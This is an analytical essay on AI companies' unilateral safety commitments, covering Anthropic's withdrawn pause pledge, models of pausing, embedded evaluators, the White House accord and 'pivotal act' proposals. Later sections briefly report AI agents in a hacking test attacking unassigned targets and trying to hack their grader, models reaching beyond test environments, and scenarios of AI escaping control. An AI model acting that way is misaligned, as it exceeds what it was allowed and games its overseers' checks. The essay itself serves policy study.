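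Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them, but now starts with looser ones and tightens them if rivals do the same or if it is far ahead. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published that April, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which leaves it free to pause but does not oblige it to.

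Anthropic gave three reasons for the overhaul. It had found the danger thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished. Because the evidence was so ambiguous, Anthropic could not make a strong case for other companies and governments to act.

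It also said that politics had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, leaving little federal interest in safety rules. Finally, it doubted that any company could implement the strongest safeguards alone. It cited RAND, an American research institute, which had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

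All of this made a unilateral pause look more likely and less useful. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace of development.

### Was it a promise?

Anthropic presented the pledge as a promise. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement about the British government's proposals, the company said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and that its commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable part. In March 2025, Anthropic still opened its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) by calling it a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

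When a critic complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens.

Hubinger now says he was describing what the policy required at the time, not whether Anthropic might change it. Habryka finds this unconvincing. He compares it to a website that tells a worried user its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them.

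In Anthropic's defence, it had always reserved the right to revise the policy with its board's approval, and Karnofsky had written publicly about escape clauses long before version 3.0. Some outsiders had always doubted the pledge. One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had called Anthropic's presentation misleading and said the company would probably not pause.

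Thomas concedes much of the critics' case. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long critique, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Thomas said the early versions contained ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". But Thomas also said that much of the wording of version 1.0, and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024, suggested a far more ironclad commitment than the company now accepts. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

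The pledge is best described as a promise that Anthropic could amend. The right to amend it is a weaker defence of the withdrawal than it sounds, because in 2023 Anthropic also said that most amendments would be small and that a substantial loosening would require an extreme emergency. In 2026 it justified a substantial loosening by pointing to what rivals might do, which is close to the excuse it had rejected in its original footnote.

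Anthropic had already allowed for that excuse in version 2.0, in 2024, so careful readers had some warning. But the 2024 clause applied only when a rival was passing a threshold without proper safeguards. As Mowshowitz points out, version 3.0 leaves Anthropic free to pass a threshold first.

Anthropic at least withdrew the promise before having to act on it. The company said it had not yet faced a choice between pausing alone and going ahead with everyone else. In this respect it behaved more like Eisenhower, who declared the United States free to resume nuclear tests in 1959 but held none, than like the Soviet Union, which resumed testing in 1961.

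### Was Anthropic right to drop it?

Even the leading critics do not think Anthropic should have kept its promise simply because it had made it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold a company accountable for breaking its word. He would like Anthropic to stop developing more capable models and campaign for a general pause, but not because of this policy, since Anthropic would then appear to be trying to hold others back after getting into trouble over its own promise.

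Karnofsky argues that the pledge had begun to distort how Anthropic assessed its models. If the company declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, it might have had to pause for years, so there was enormous pressure to find that the model had not. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but he says he felt the pressure himself.

The LessWrong commenter aysja drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Aysja argued that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate a danger, removing that prospect makes it easier to be honest but also easier to release a dangerous model. Aysja added that uncertainty about a model's danger should be a reason for more caution.

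This is a serious objection to Anthropic judging itself, but it applies equally to the old policy. Under every version, Anthropic decides whether its models have become dangerous, so the pledge could have restrained it only if it was willing to reach that conclusion despite the expense. Compulsory outside review would do more to solve this than restoring the pledge, but version 3.0 requires it only in narrow circumstances.

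Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the pledge and paused when the pledge required it, but Anthropic believed it would then fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the pledge and used the 2024 escape clause, but it would then have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the pledge and explained why. Williams and Freund think this last option was the best of the three, although their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative.

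Karnofsky has another argument against waiting to use the escape clause. He thinks that in the current political climate, hardly anyone would have reacted to a public admission of danger, which some people hoped would shock governments into acting. He also thinks other companies would have learned that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company could persuade the others, and this doubt is important to his case. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. He rejects the label "prisoner's dilemma", but such a company resembles developer B when taking advantage has a payoff of 5, in which case B would carry on however much it trusted A.

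These arguments justify removing the pledge better than they justify replacing it with so little. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Neither commitment would have forced Anthropic to stop while others continued, and outsiders could have checked whether it complied.

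### What did the withdrawal cost?

Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's reversal made trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments. He thinks it will make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety and encourage those who want to race. He also objects to Anthropic calling anything in version 3.0 a commitment, and would accept only that the company is "intending" to do what it describes.

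If people lost trust because they had relied on the pledge, some should be able to say what they did because of it. Karnofsky said he was somewhat surprised by how little specific evidence he had seen of people basing important plans on it. Habryka gave the most specific example. He says that because Anthropic had committed to stopping China from stealing its models, several people he knew in AI safety assumed that American companies could do this and based their strategies on that assumption. But a commenter who had discussed the same security problem with funders and policy researchers did not remember anyone mentioning Anthropic's policy.

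There is better evidence that the pledge helped Anthropic attract staff and sympathy. Ruben Bloom, a critic of the company, says its employees told him in 2022 that he could worry less because Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI. When Anthropic abandoned that idea, he says, the scaling policy became the new reason not to worry. Thomas thinks talk of staying behind the frontier did more for recruitment, but he agrees the policy played some role.

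Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, raised a possible harm to the public, saying that Anthropic used the pledge to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to firm regulation. Thomas replied that the intention was to make regulation easier by showing that such commitments worked. That is consistent with supporters' early arguments. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, for example, called voluntary action insufficient and predicted that company policies would help governments to regulate. The policies did help with transparency laws, but nobody can know whether governments would have passed stricter laws without them.

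Most of this is testimony from people who follow AI safety closely, and some of them had little trust to begin with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, said he had never had any faith in the policy. In early 2024, Habryka and Hubinger disagreed about whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, so Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026, the market probability of that happening was about zero.

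As in the earlier example of a broken pledge, how much trust the others should have lost in Anthropic depends on how many trustworthy companies would have done the same. If Karnofsky is right about the pledge's effects, many would have done so. A company that had spoken less confidently beforehand would have had less to explain when it withdrew.

### Did rivals respond?

Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent. This would do serious harm, because many of those companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

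In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic did not withdraw its pledge until ten months later, so the withdrawal cannot have caused OpenAI's policy.

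OpenAI added its escape clause six months after Anthropic did. It may have copied Anthropic, or both may have seen the same problem. By the spring of 2025, two of the leading developers had said they might relax their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones, and each could see that the other had said so. A company that expects its rival to use such a clause has less reason to hold back, so the clauses may have damaged cooperation as much as Anthropic's later and much more public withdrawal of its pledge.

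Rivals may also have learned from the public reaction that it is safer to promise little or nothing. According to Mowshowitz, almost all mainstream coverage described Anthropic as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. The physicist Max Tegmark mocked the company as saying in 2024 that it would keep those promises and "Nvm" (never mind) in 2026. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but thought it should still face the consequences. One of his readers complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they had punished OpenAI for laughing at the idea of safety.

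These critics do not run rival AI companies, though, so their anger is weak evidence of how willing those companies would be to work with Anthropic on a later agreement, where lost trust would do the most harm.

### Would an openly conditional promise have done better?

Mowshowitz argues that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so from the start, because this gives the others more reason to join. The game between developers A and B supports his argument. Suppose each can see what the other is doing, and A announces that it will restrain itself if B does and carry on if B carries on. B then gets 4 by restraining itself and 2 by carrying on, because it can no longer take advantage of A. This holds whether B would have got 3 or 5 by taking advantage. A also avoids the 0 it would get by restraining itself alone.

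In practice, AI companies cannot see each other this clearly. Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to know what safeguards its competitors have, or how capable their unreleased models are. A promise that takes effect only when every rival meets a standard also becomes less likely to take effect as the number of rivals grows. If each of five rivals has an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five do is about 33 percent. The terms can also be unclear, as in the Soviet testing pledge of 1959, which left open whether France counted.

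In the appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic does not name the competitors it has in mind or say what evidence would satisfy it, and it makes the decision itself, so a rival willing to hold back if Anthropic did could not be confident that Anthropic would respond. The promise would be much more useful to rivals if Anthropic named the companies and let an outside body decide whether they had met the standard.

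A conditional promise would also have earned Anthropic less credit in 2023, because a developer with no interest in safety could have made the same promise, expecting that its rivals would never meet the condition. A promise that depended entirely on rivals might not have given Anthropic's staff the same reason to build the classifiers.

But Anthropic could have promised the level 3 safeguards outright and made only the higher levels depend on other companies or on regulation. It was later able to provide the level 3 safeguards alone at reasonable cost, and it says it recognised in 2023 that some of the higher-level safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. METR was also suggesting escape clauses at the time, under which a company that went ahead because of its rivals would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that doing so was no longer safe.

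A policy divided in this way would probably have done better. Other companies and lawmakers mostly adopted the practice of publishing a safety framework, which did not depend on anyone promising to pause alone. Anthropic would have had a smaller promise to break. And in 2023, when Karnofsky thinks the prospects for strong regulation were near their peak, a leading developer would have told governments that it did not expect to be able to manage the worst dangers alone.

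## Pausing alone or admitting outside evaluators: the choice before one company in 2026

In June 2026, four months after withdrawing its pledge to pause, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would achieve little. In September it took a smaller step on its own, promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI made the same promise within hours, and by the end of the month six companies had signed a White House accord that calls for outside audits. Few unilateral steps have been matched so quickly, but OpenAI had its own reasons to agree.

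### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing more and more of its research to its own models. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. If the trend continued, an AI system might eventually design and build its own successor, a process called recursive self-improvement, and people might lose control of what it built. Anthropic therefore thought the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development.

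It did not think one company could provide that option. It wrote that a unilateral pause "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less", because another company would take the lead and no wider deliberation would begin. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A company that secretly carried on could take the lead.

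Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if a system of checks existed and the other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is close to the openly conditional promise that critics of the old pledge had asked for. It requires no restraint from Anthropic until somebody builds the checks, though the company said it would help build them.

The day before, OpenAI had written that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). OpenAI thought democratic governments should make the rules. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on existing state laws, with a stronger role for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

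This objection is about who has the right to decide. It is stronger against a company that limits what others can do than against one that stops its own work, since a company doesn't need a government's permission to train fewer models. Anthropic limited others in this way a few days later with Claude Fable 5. But OpenAI's position also gave it a respectable reason not to follow a rival that paused, because it could say it was waiting for the government.

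### The case for pausing anyway

People who favour a unilateral pause think Anthropic underrates the alarm it would cause. In one fictional news report from the spring of 2026, the company halts all training of new models but keeps selling existing ones. Anthropic loses perhaps $200 billion in value, and share prices fall across the industry. OpenAI praises Anthropic's conscience and offers jobs to Anthropic's staff. Politicians who had dismissed warnings about AI start to listen, because the loss is too large for a publicity stunt. A neglected bill against new data centres gains sponsors, five governments call for emergency talks, and China's foreign ministry expresses deep concern.

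Even in this story, no other company stops. The pause works, so far as it does, by frightening governments, which could then stop everyone.

A loss on that scale would be a very costly signal that Anthropic was sincere, but it would not show that Anthropic was right. An AI company can be sincerely mistaken about its own model, whereas the country in Brandt and Nannerup's pollution model knows how much harm it suffers. In the story, the company says little more than that its safety techniques are inadequate, and sceptical readers replied that this would puzzle real governments rather than persuade them. They argued that Anthropic would first have to publish evidence that its newest model was dangerous, get outside experts to confirm it, and show that no other company knew how to fix the problem.

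A more modest proposal is for Anthropic to pause for about three months, let outsiders verify the pause, and invite other developers to join. Supporters point to the attention Anthropic got from governments when it withheld Mythos. But officials were worried about that model's hacking abilities in particular, which suggests that the evidence of danger mattered at least as much as Anthropic's sacrifice in withholding it.

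Much of the disagreement is about what rivals would do. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, thought some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. Supporters of a pause reply that the heads of rival companies have talked about stopping if everyone else did. But saying this is easy, and a pause by Anthropic alone would not meet their condition.

The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic's lead is worth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the leading company is better able to move others towards safer practices, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Giving up the lead sacrifices some safety if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would replace it. But if nobody knows how to control a much stronger system, it hardly matters which company builds one first,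 and giving up the lead may be worthwhile for even a small chance of a wider halt.

A company's pause can probably serve as a warning only once, because if the company learns little and resumes, its next pause will alarm nobody. That is a reason to wait until more researchers at other companies share the worry. Amodei had another reason for waiting, which he thinks no longer applies. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He thought researchers could learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

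### How long a leader can hold back

A three-month pause carries very different risks from a two-year pause. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models how long a leading country can hold back before a follower overtakes it. In the model, the follower advances through its own research and by copying what the leader has already worked out. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows.

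In an invented example, the leader is 30 points ahead on a capability scale. Each month the follower gains 1 point from its own research and a tenth of the gap, initially 3 points, by copying. The leader also gains 4 points a month, so the gap stays at 30 points, or seven and a half months of progress.

If the leader halts, the follower needs about 14 months to catch up, rather than seven and a half, because copying slows as the gap narrows. When the gap is down to 10 points, for example, copying adds only 1 point a month. The catch-up time is ln(1 + *dG*/*a*)/*d*, where *G* is the gap when the leader halts, *a* is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and *d* is the share of the remaining gap it copies each month. Here that is ln(4)/0.1.

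If the leader slows to a speed *v* instead of halting, the gap drifts towards (*v* − *a*)/*d*.

| Leader's speed (points a month) | Gap after 12 months | How long it could then halt and stay ahead | When the follower overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (full speed) | 30 | 13.9 months | Never |
| 2 | 16 | 9.6 months | Never |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.4 months | After 19.5 months |
| 0 (halt) | 2 | 1.9 months | After 13.9 months |

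The follower overtakes only if the leader advances more slowly than the follower's own research, which here adds 1 point a month. But a leader that slows to 2 points a month still shortens the pause it could take in an emergency and stay ahead. At the start, that pause could last almost 14 months. A year later it could last less than 10, and eventually only about 7. The leader might need those lost months more later, when its models are more dangerous.

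Gan finds a related problem with two of the domestic safety rules he considers. They lower the risk from the leader's own AI but raise the risk to the world, because they slow the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up with very powerful systems.

A short pause does less harm to the leader's position. If the leader in the example halts for three months and then returns to full speed, it stays ahead. The gap falls to about 20 points, then slowly recovers because a closer follower has less to copy.

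In Gan's fuller model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch a halted leader. If the leader alone pauses for those 12 months but continues its safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80 percent to 29 percent. If both countries pause for 12 months, it falls only slightly further, to 27 percent.

These results depend heavily on assuming that the danger from both countries ends when the first one completes its transition to AI that surpasses human scientists. If the other country instead finishes its dangerous development afterwards, even a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79 percent. Gan took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the numbers illustrative.

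The model describes countries, and a single company could probably pause for less time before a rival caught up. When Gan gives the follower the same computing power as the leader, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Anthropic's closest competitors are American companies, which export controls don't hold back. In the simple example, suppose a rival is only 10 points behind and gains 3 points a month from its own research. It also moves at 4 points a month, but it would catch a halted leader in less than three months. Anthropic's claim that a pause would change which company leads is therefore plausible for a long pause but doubtful for a short one, unless a rival is very close.

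Gan also calculates what inspections can add if two countries agree to pause. In his example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if the other finds out in time and resumes its own work. If the chance of being caught in time is 32 percent, cheating yields an average of 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would miss most of it.

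But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat could reach the frontier sooner. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 after two years. Inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more. After about 19 months, the cost of deterring a cheat exceeds what either country gains from the agreement. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. Developers that learn now how to run inspections cheaply could make a later pause last longer, even if none is willing to pause yet.

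### Evaluators with desks and badges

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether Anthropic followed its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, Anthropic planned to give them desks, badges, laptops and roughly the same permissions as its own risk assessment teams. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and suggested METR, the non-profit that came up with the original idea for Anthropic's scaling policy, as the kind of organisation that could do the job.

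This was the first of three steps. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and called on governments to require it of other leading developers. Amodei said that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

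A company takes much less risk by admitting outside evaluators on its own than by pausing on its own. A rival that doesn't do the same gains little, apart from any advantage it gets from the time and secrecy the company loses. Evaluators also provide a way to check whether a developer is keeping its word, which a later agreement would need. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also restrict them, as the Soviets did with the American seismologists in Kazakhstan, and its rivals will learn only what the evaluators are free to disclose.

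### Why OpenAI agreed within hours

Sam Altman replied the same day. He agreed about pacing, called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was selling Anthropic data-centre capacity, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address one of Amodei's main worries, AI that companies use internally to build more AI. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man had endorsed the full plan.

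Anthropic announced a concession and took it on without waiting for a promise, and OpenAI matched it almost at once. This looked like the reciprocation Osgood hoped for, but OpenAI may have been considering the step already, since companies seldom settle such matters so quickly. Altman said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI had also called for independent verification in a policy statement published before Amodei's essay.

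The recent break-in gave OpenAI a strong motive to show that outsiders could check on it, whatever Anthropic did. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. By Amodei's account, they went after unassigned targets unrelated to the task and tried to hack the system grading them. METR published an investigation in August.

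The company's own staff were another influence. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter that called for an international effort, lists 1,171 employees of leading AI companies as signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. They asked the US government to support developing technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. John Schulman, the chief scientist of another developer, Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

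The letter may have built more trust than Amodei's essay. After July, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic could each see that senior people at the other company wanted the option of slowing down, which is the kind of reassurance players need in an assurance game.

Still, OpenAI did not promise to embed evaluators in the six weeks or so between the letter and Amodei's essay, and when Altman did promise it, he adopted Amodei's idea of employee-like access. The break-in and the letter better explain why OpenAI was willing, while Amodei's announcement better explains why it acted that day and in that form. Kennedy's speech in 1963 probably worked in much the same way, by giving the Soviet Union a good moment to agree when it already had reasons to.

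The exchange left untested the letter's claim about competitive pressure, because neither company had to slow down to admit evaluators.

Altman told Fortune the same day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" given the worries about safety. This looked more like a sacrifice, but he may have given up very little, because his finance chief had told employees the month before that a listing could come as early as 2027.

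### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document says that companies developing the most advanced models should monitor them during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

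*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for the accord to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it at the state dinner for Xi Jinping. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) adds that he sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and that they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who helped to bring in other companies. Zuckerberg also sent round a draft. The accord was therefore not the next stage of a chain that Anthropic started, though Amodei encouraged that reading a little when he wrote in November that it "advocated similar steps across the industry".

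Zuckerberg may have taken the idea of outside evaluators from Amodei's essay, which was then less than three weeks old. He may equally have wanted to show that the industry did not need new laws, although the accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. The influence of the break-ins is clearer. Under the accord, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

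The accord's terms are also weaker than what Amodei had promised. An auditor who visited once a year could presumably satisfy them, whereas an embedded evaluator would be on site while the company trained its models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The accord also does not limit the pace of development. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

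Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal duties, and it gives so few details about how the audits should work that outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company has complied. Anthropic had at least started on its own promise by November, when Amodei reported that it was working with embedded evaluators.

### Suspicion of Anthropic's motives

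In his September essay, Amodei called for both eventual coordination with China and measures to keep China behind. He supported restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models better against theft, and preventing unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from another developer's model. In November he added that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

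In Gan's model, export controls and better security would each make it safer for a leader to hold back, so a developer who wants to slow down might also want these measures. In the simple example, if export controls halved the follower's own research, the time it needed to catch a halted leader would rise from about 14 months to more than 19. If better security halved its copying instead, the time would rise to about 18 months.

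The same measures make a joint pause less attractive to the follower. If joint restraint means staying in second place, China may value it at less than the 4 that each side gets in the game between developers A and B. If that value fell below 3, China would rather carry on while the United States restrained itself, however much it trusted the United States. Before September, a commentary published by Fudan University in Shanghai had already noted that Anthropic's June proposal for a pause came with strict limitations.

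Amodei's second step needed a US government willing to help companies coordinate, because an agreement among competitors to limit their progress could break competition law. Trump ruled out slowing down less than two weeks after the essay appeared. The accord he signed a few days later was consistent with this position, since it let companies promise more checking without promising to slow down.

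Other critics suspected a commercial motive. According to Quartz, Anthropic filed confidentially to go public in the same week that it made its June argument about pausing, shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing for advanced models a few days later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

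This argument has some merit. A common speed limit would suit a company that is already ahead, and evaluators might reassure investors as well as the public. But a company preparing to sell shares also takes a risk when it says its industry is advancing too fast. Anthropic could have admitted evaluators out of self-interest or good faith, so the decision is weak evidence of either. A long pause would be better evidence of good faith because it would be so expensive, though it might not convince everyone. In the fictional account, one commentator calls Anthropic's pause a sophisticated attempt at regulatory capture, meaning that the company is trying to shape the rules in its own favour.

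### What Amodei proposed next

Amodei's November essay describes how he thinks one company's example spreads, through a process that depends little on trust. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

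Competition for staff could lead rivals to copy Anthropic's safety practices even if they thought the company was entirely cynical. This should work best for practices that take little effort relative to the value of the staff they attract, such as publishing a safety framework or admitting evaluators. It is much less likely to make a rival stop training its next model. The evidence for this effect is mostly Amodei's own experience, and he has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic improves its competitors.

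He still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that it could let authoritarian states get ahead and would delay AI's benefits, and that careful developers can build AI safely. If Anthropic no longer believed that last point, he writes, it would stop. This restores a conditional promise to halt, but the condition is much vaguer than those in the 2023 pledge, and Anthropic again decides whether it is met.

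Instead of a pause, he proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. One suggestion is that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. If every leading American developer had to wait, none would lose ground to the others, and the wait would use up only part of the 12-month lead that Gan's leading country has over its follower.

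Anthropic has started to act ahead of the law. Amodei says that it has already taken a number of actions alone as "first steps" towards following the framework, and that it hopes to formalize them over time. This wording is much more cautious than the language of 2023, which is understandable after the withdrawal of the pledge. But rivals cannot rely on a hope, and nobody can check whether Anthropic has kept to it. If the company wrote down what each step required, its embedded evaluators could report whether it had complied and whether they had seen the kind of evidence that Amodei says should make Anthropic stop.

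## Proposals to stop other developers by acting alone

A company that pauses development or lets evaluators in restrains only itself. Some people who expect advanced AI to be disastrous think this cannot be enough, because one careless developer could still cause the disaster even if all the careful ones stopped. They have considered whether a single group or government should stop everyone else, by force if necessary. Nobody is known to have tried this, so the debate relies on arguments and a few comparisons with loosely similar cases.

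### Why Yudkowsky thinks one group may have to act

AI safety researchers call such a step a "pivotal act". *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* gives the term a deliberately strict definition, an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and notes that people are often tempted to stretch it. According to Arbital's *Pivotal act*, researchers first used "pivotal" for hugely significant events of any kind, including catastrophes, but by late 2021 they used it only for good events that decisively improve humanity's chances. Most of the argument is about one kind of pivotal act, in which a group uses powerful AI to prevent everyone else from building dangerous AI.

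In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defined the term, explained why such an act might be necessary. He believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) built with existing methods would almost certainly kill everyone. He argued that deciding not to build it would only postpone the problem, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Even if every large developer held back, smaller ones would eventually gain that ability unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide.

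Yudkowsky argues that building a weak, harmless AI would not help either, because it would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the first group to have AGI must use it to stop the other groups while there are still few of them. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI models. He says he does not advocate this and uses it only to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

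Yudkowsky also thinks that any AI able to stop every other developer would be dangerous because of that ability, and that its makers would have to get it right on the first try. He does not believe anyone is on course to build such an AI safely, so his argument is less of a plan than it first appears. The argument also fails if governments can restrict the chips, or if making AGI safe turns out to be easy enough for most developers.

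### Critch's objections

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that AI laboratories should forcibly shut each other down. He examined their argument in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022). They argue that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI. Critch agrees with both premises, except that he would say "the world allows" in the second, because the decision does not belong to one group.

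Some advocates of acting alone conclude that a group that builds AGI should use it to destroy its competitors' hardware. Critch thinks this does not follow, because the group will probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI, so the group does not have to do everything itself at the last minute.

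Critch also argues that merely planning such an act does harm, possibly for years before anyone could carry it out. The group would have to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with the group. As it grew, its members would start to suspect one another of opposing the plan. If they built a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

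Rivals would find out about such a plan, if only because employees change jobs. The rivals would then fear for their property, and even for their physical safety in case an attack went wrong. Critch expects them to race harder and take more risks. In the game between developers A and B, B gets 4 when both restrain themselves, but B can't count on that payoff if it believes A will use the time to prepare to shut it down. If A tried to hide the plan and B discovered it, B would have reason to doubt all of A's other promises.

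These are predictions. Critch had no example of a laboratory that adopted the idea of a pivotal act and lost its partners, because by his account the leading laboratories rejected it. The closest case may be the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5, which critics soon called sabotage even though it destroyed nothing. A company that planned to disable its competitors could expect a much worse reaction.

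One commenter on Critch's argument thought the group's original attitude toward unilateral action would hardly matter, because a well-aligned AGI would persuade the group to act unilaterally if that was a good idea and dissuade it if not. But the damage Critch describes happens before the AGI exists, and rivals would have little reason to trust advice from a competitor's AGI.

Critch wants humanity to have some way of shutting down hardware in an emergency, such as an AI that has escaped onto the internet, but he objects to AI developers preparing it. Skeptical commenters mostly doubted that anyone else would prepare it. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who favour pivotal acts are simply more pessimistic than Critch about persuading global institutions.

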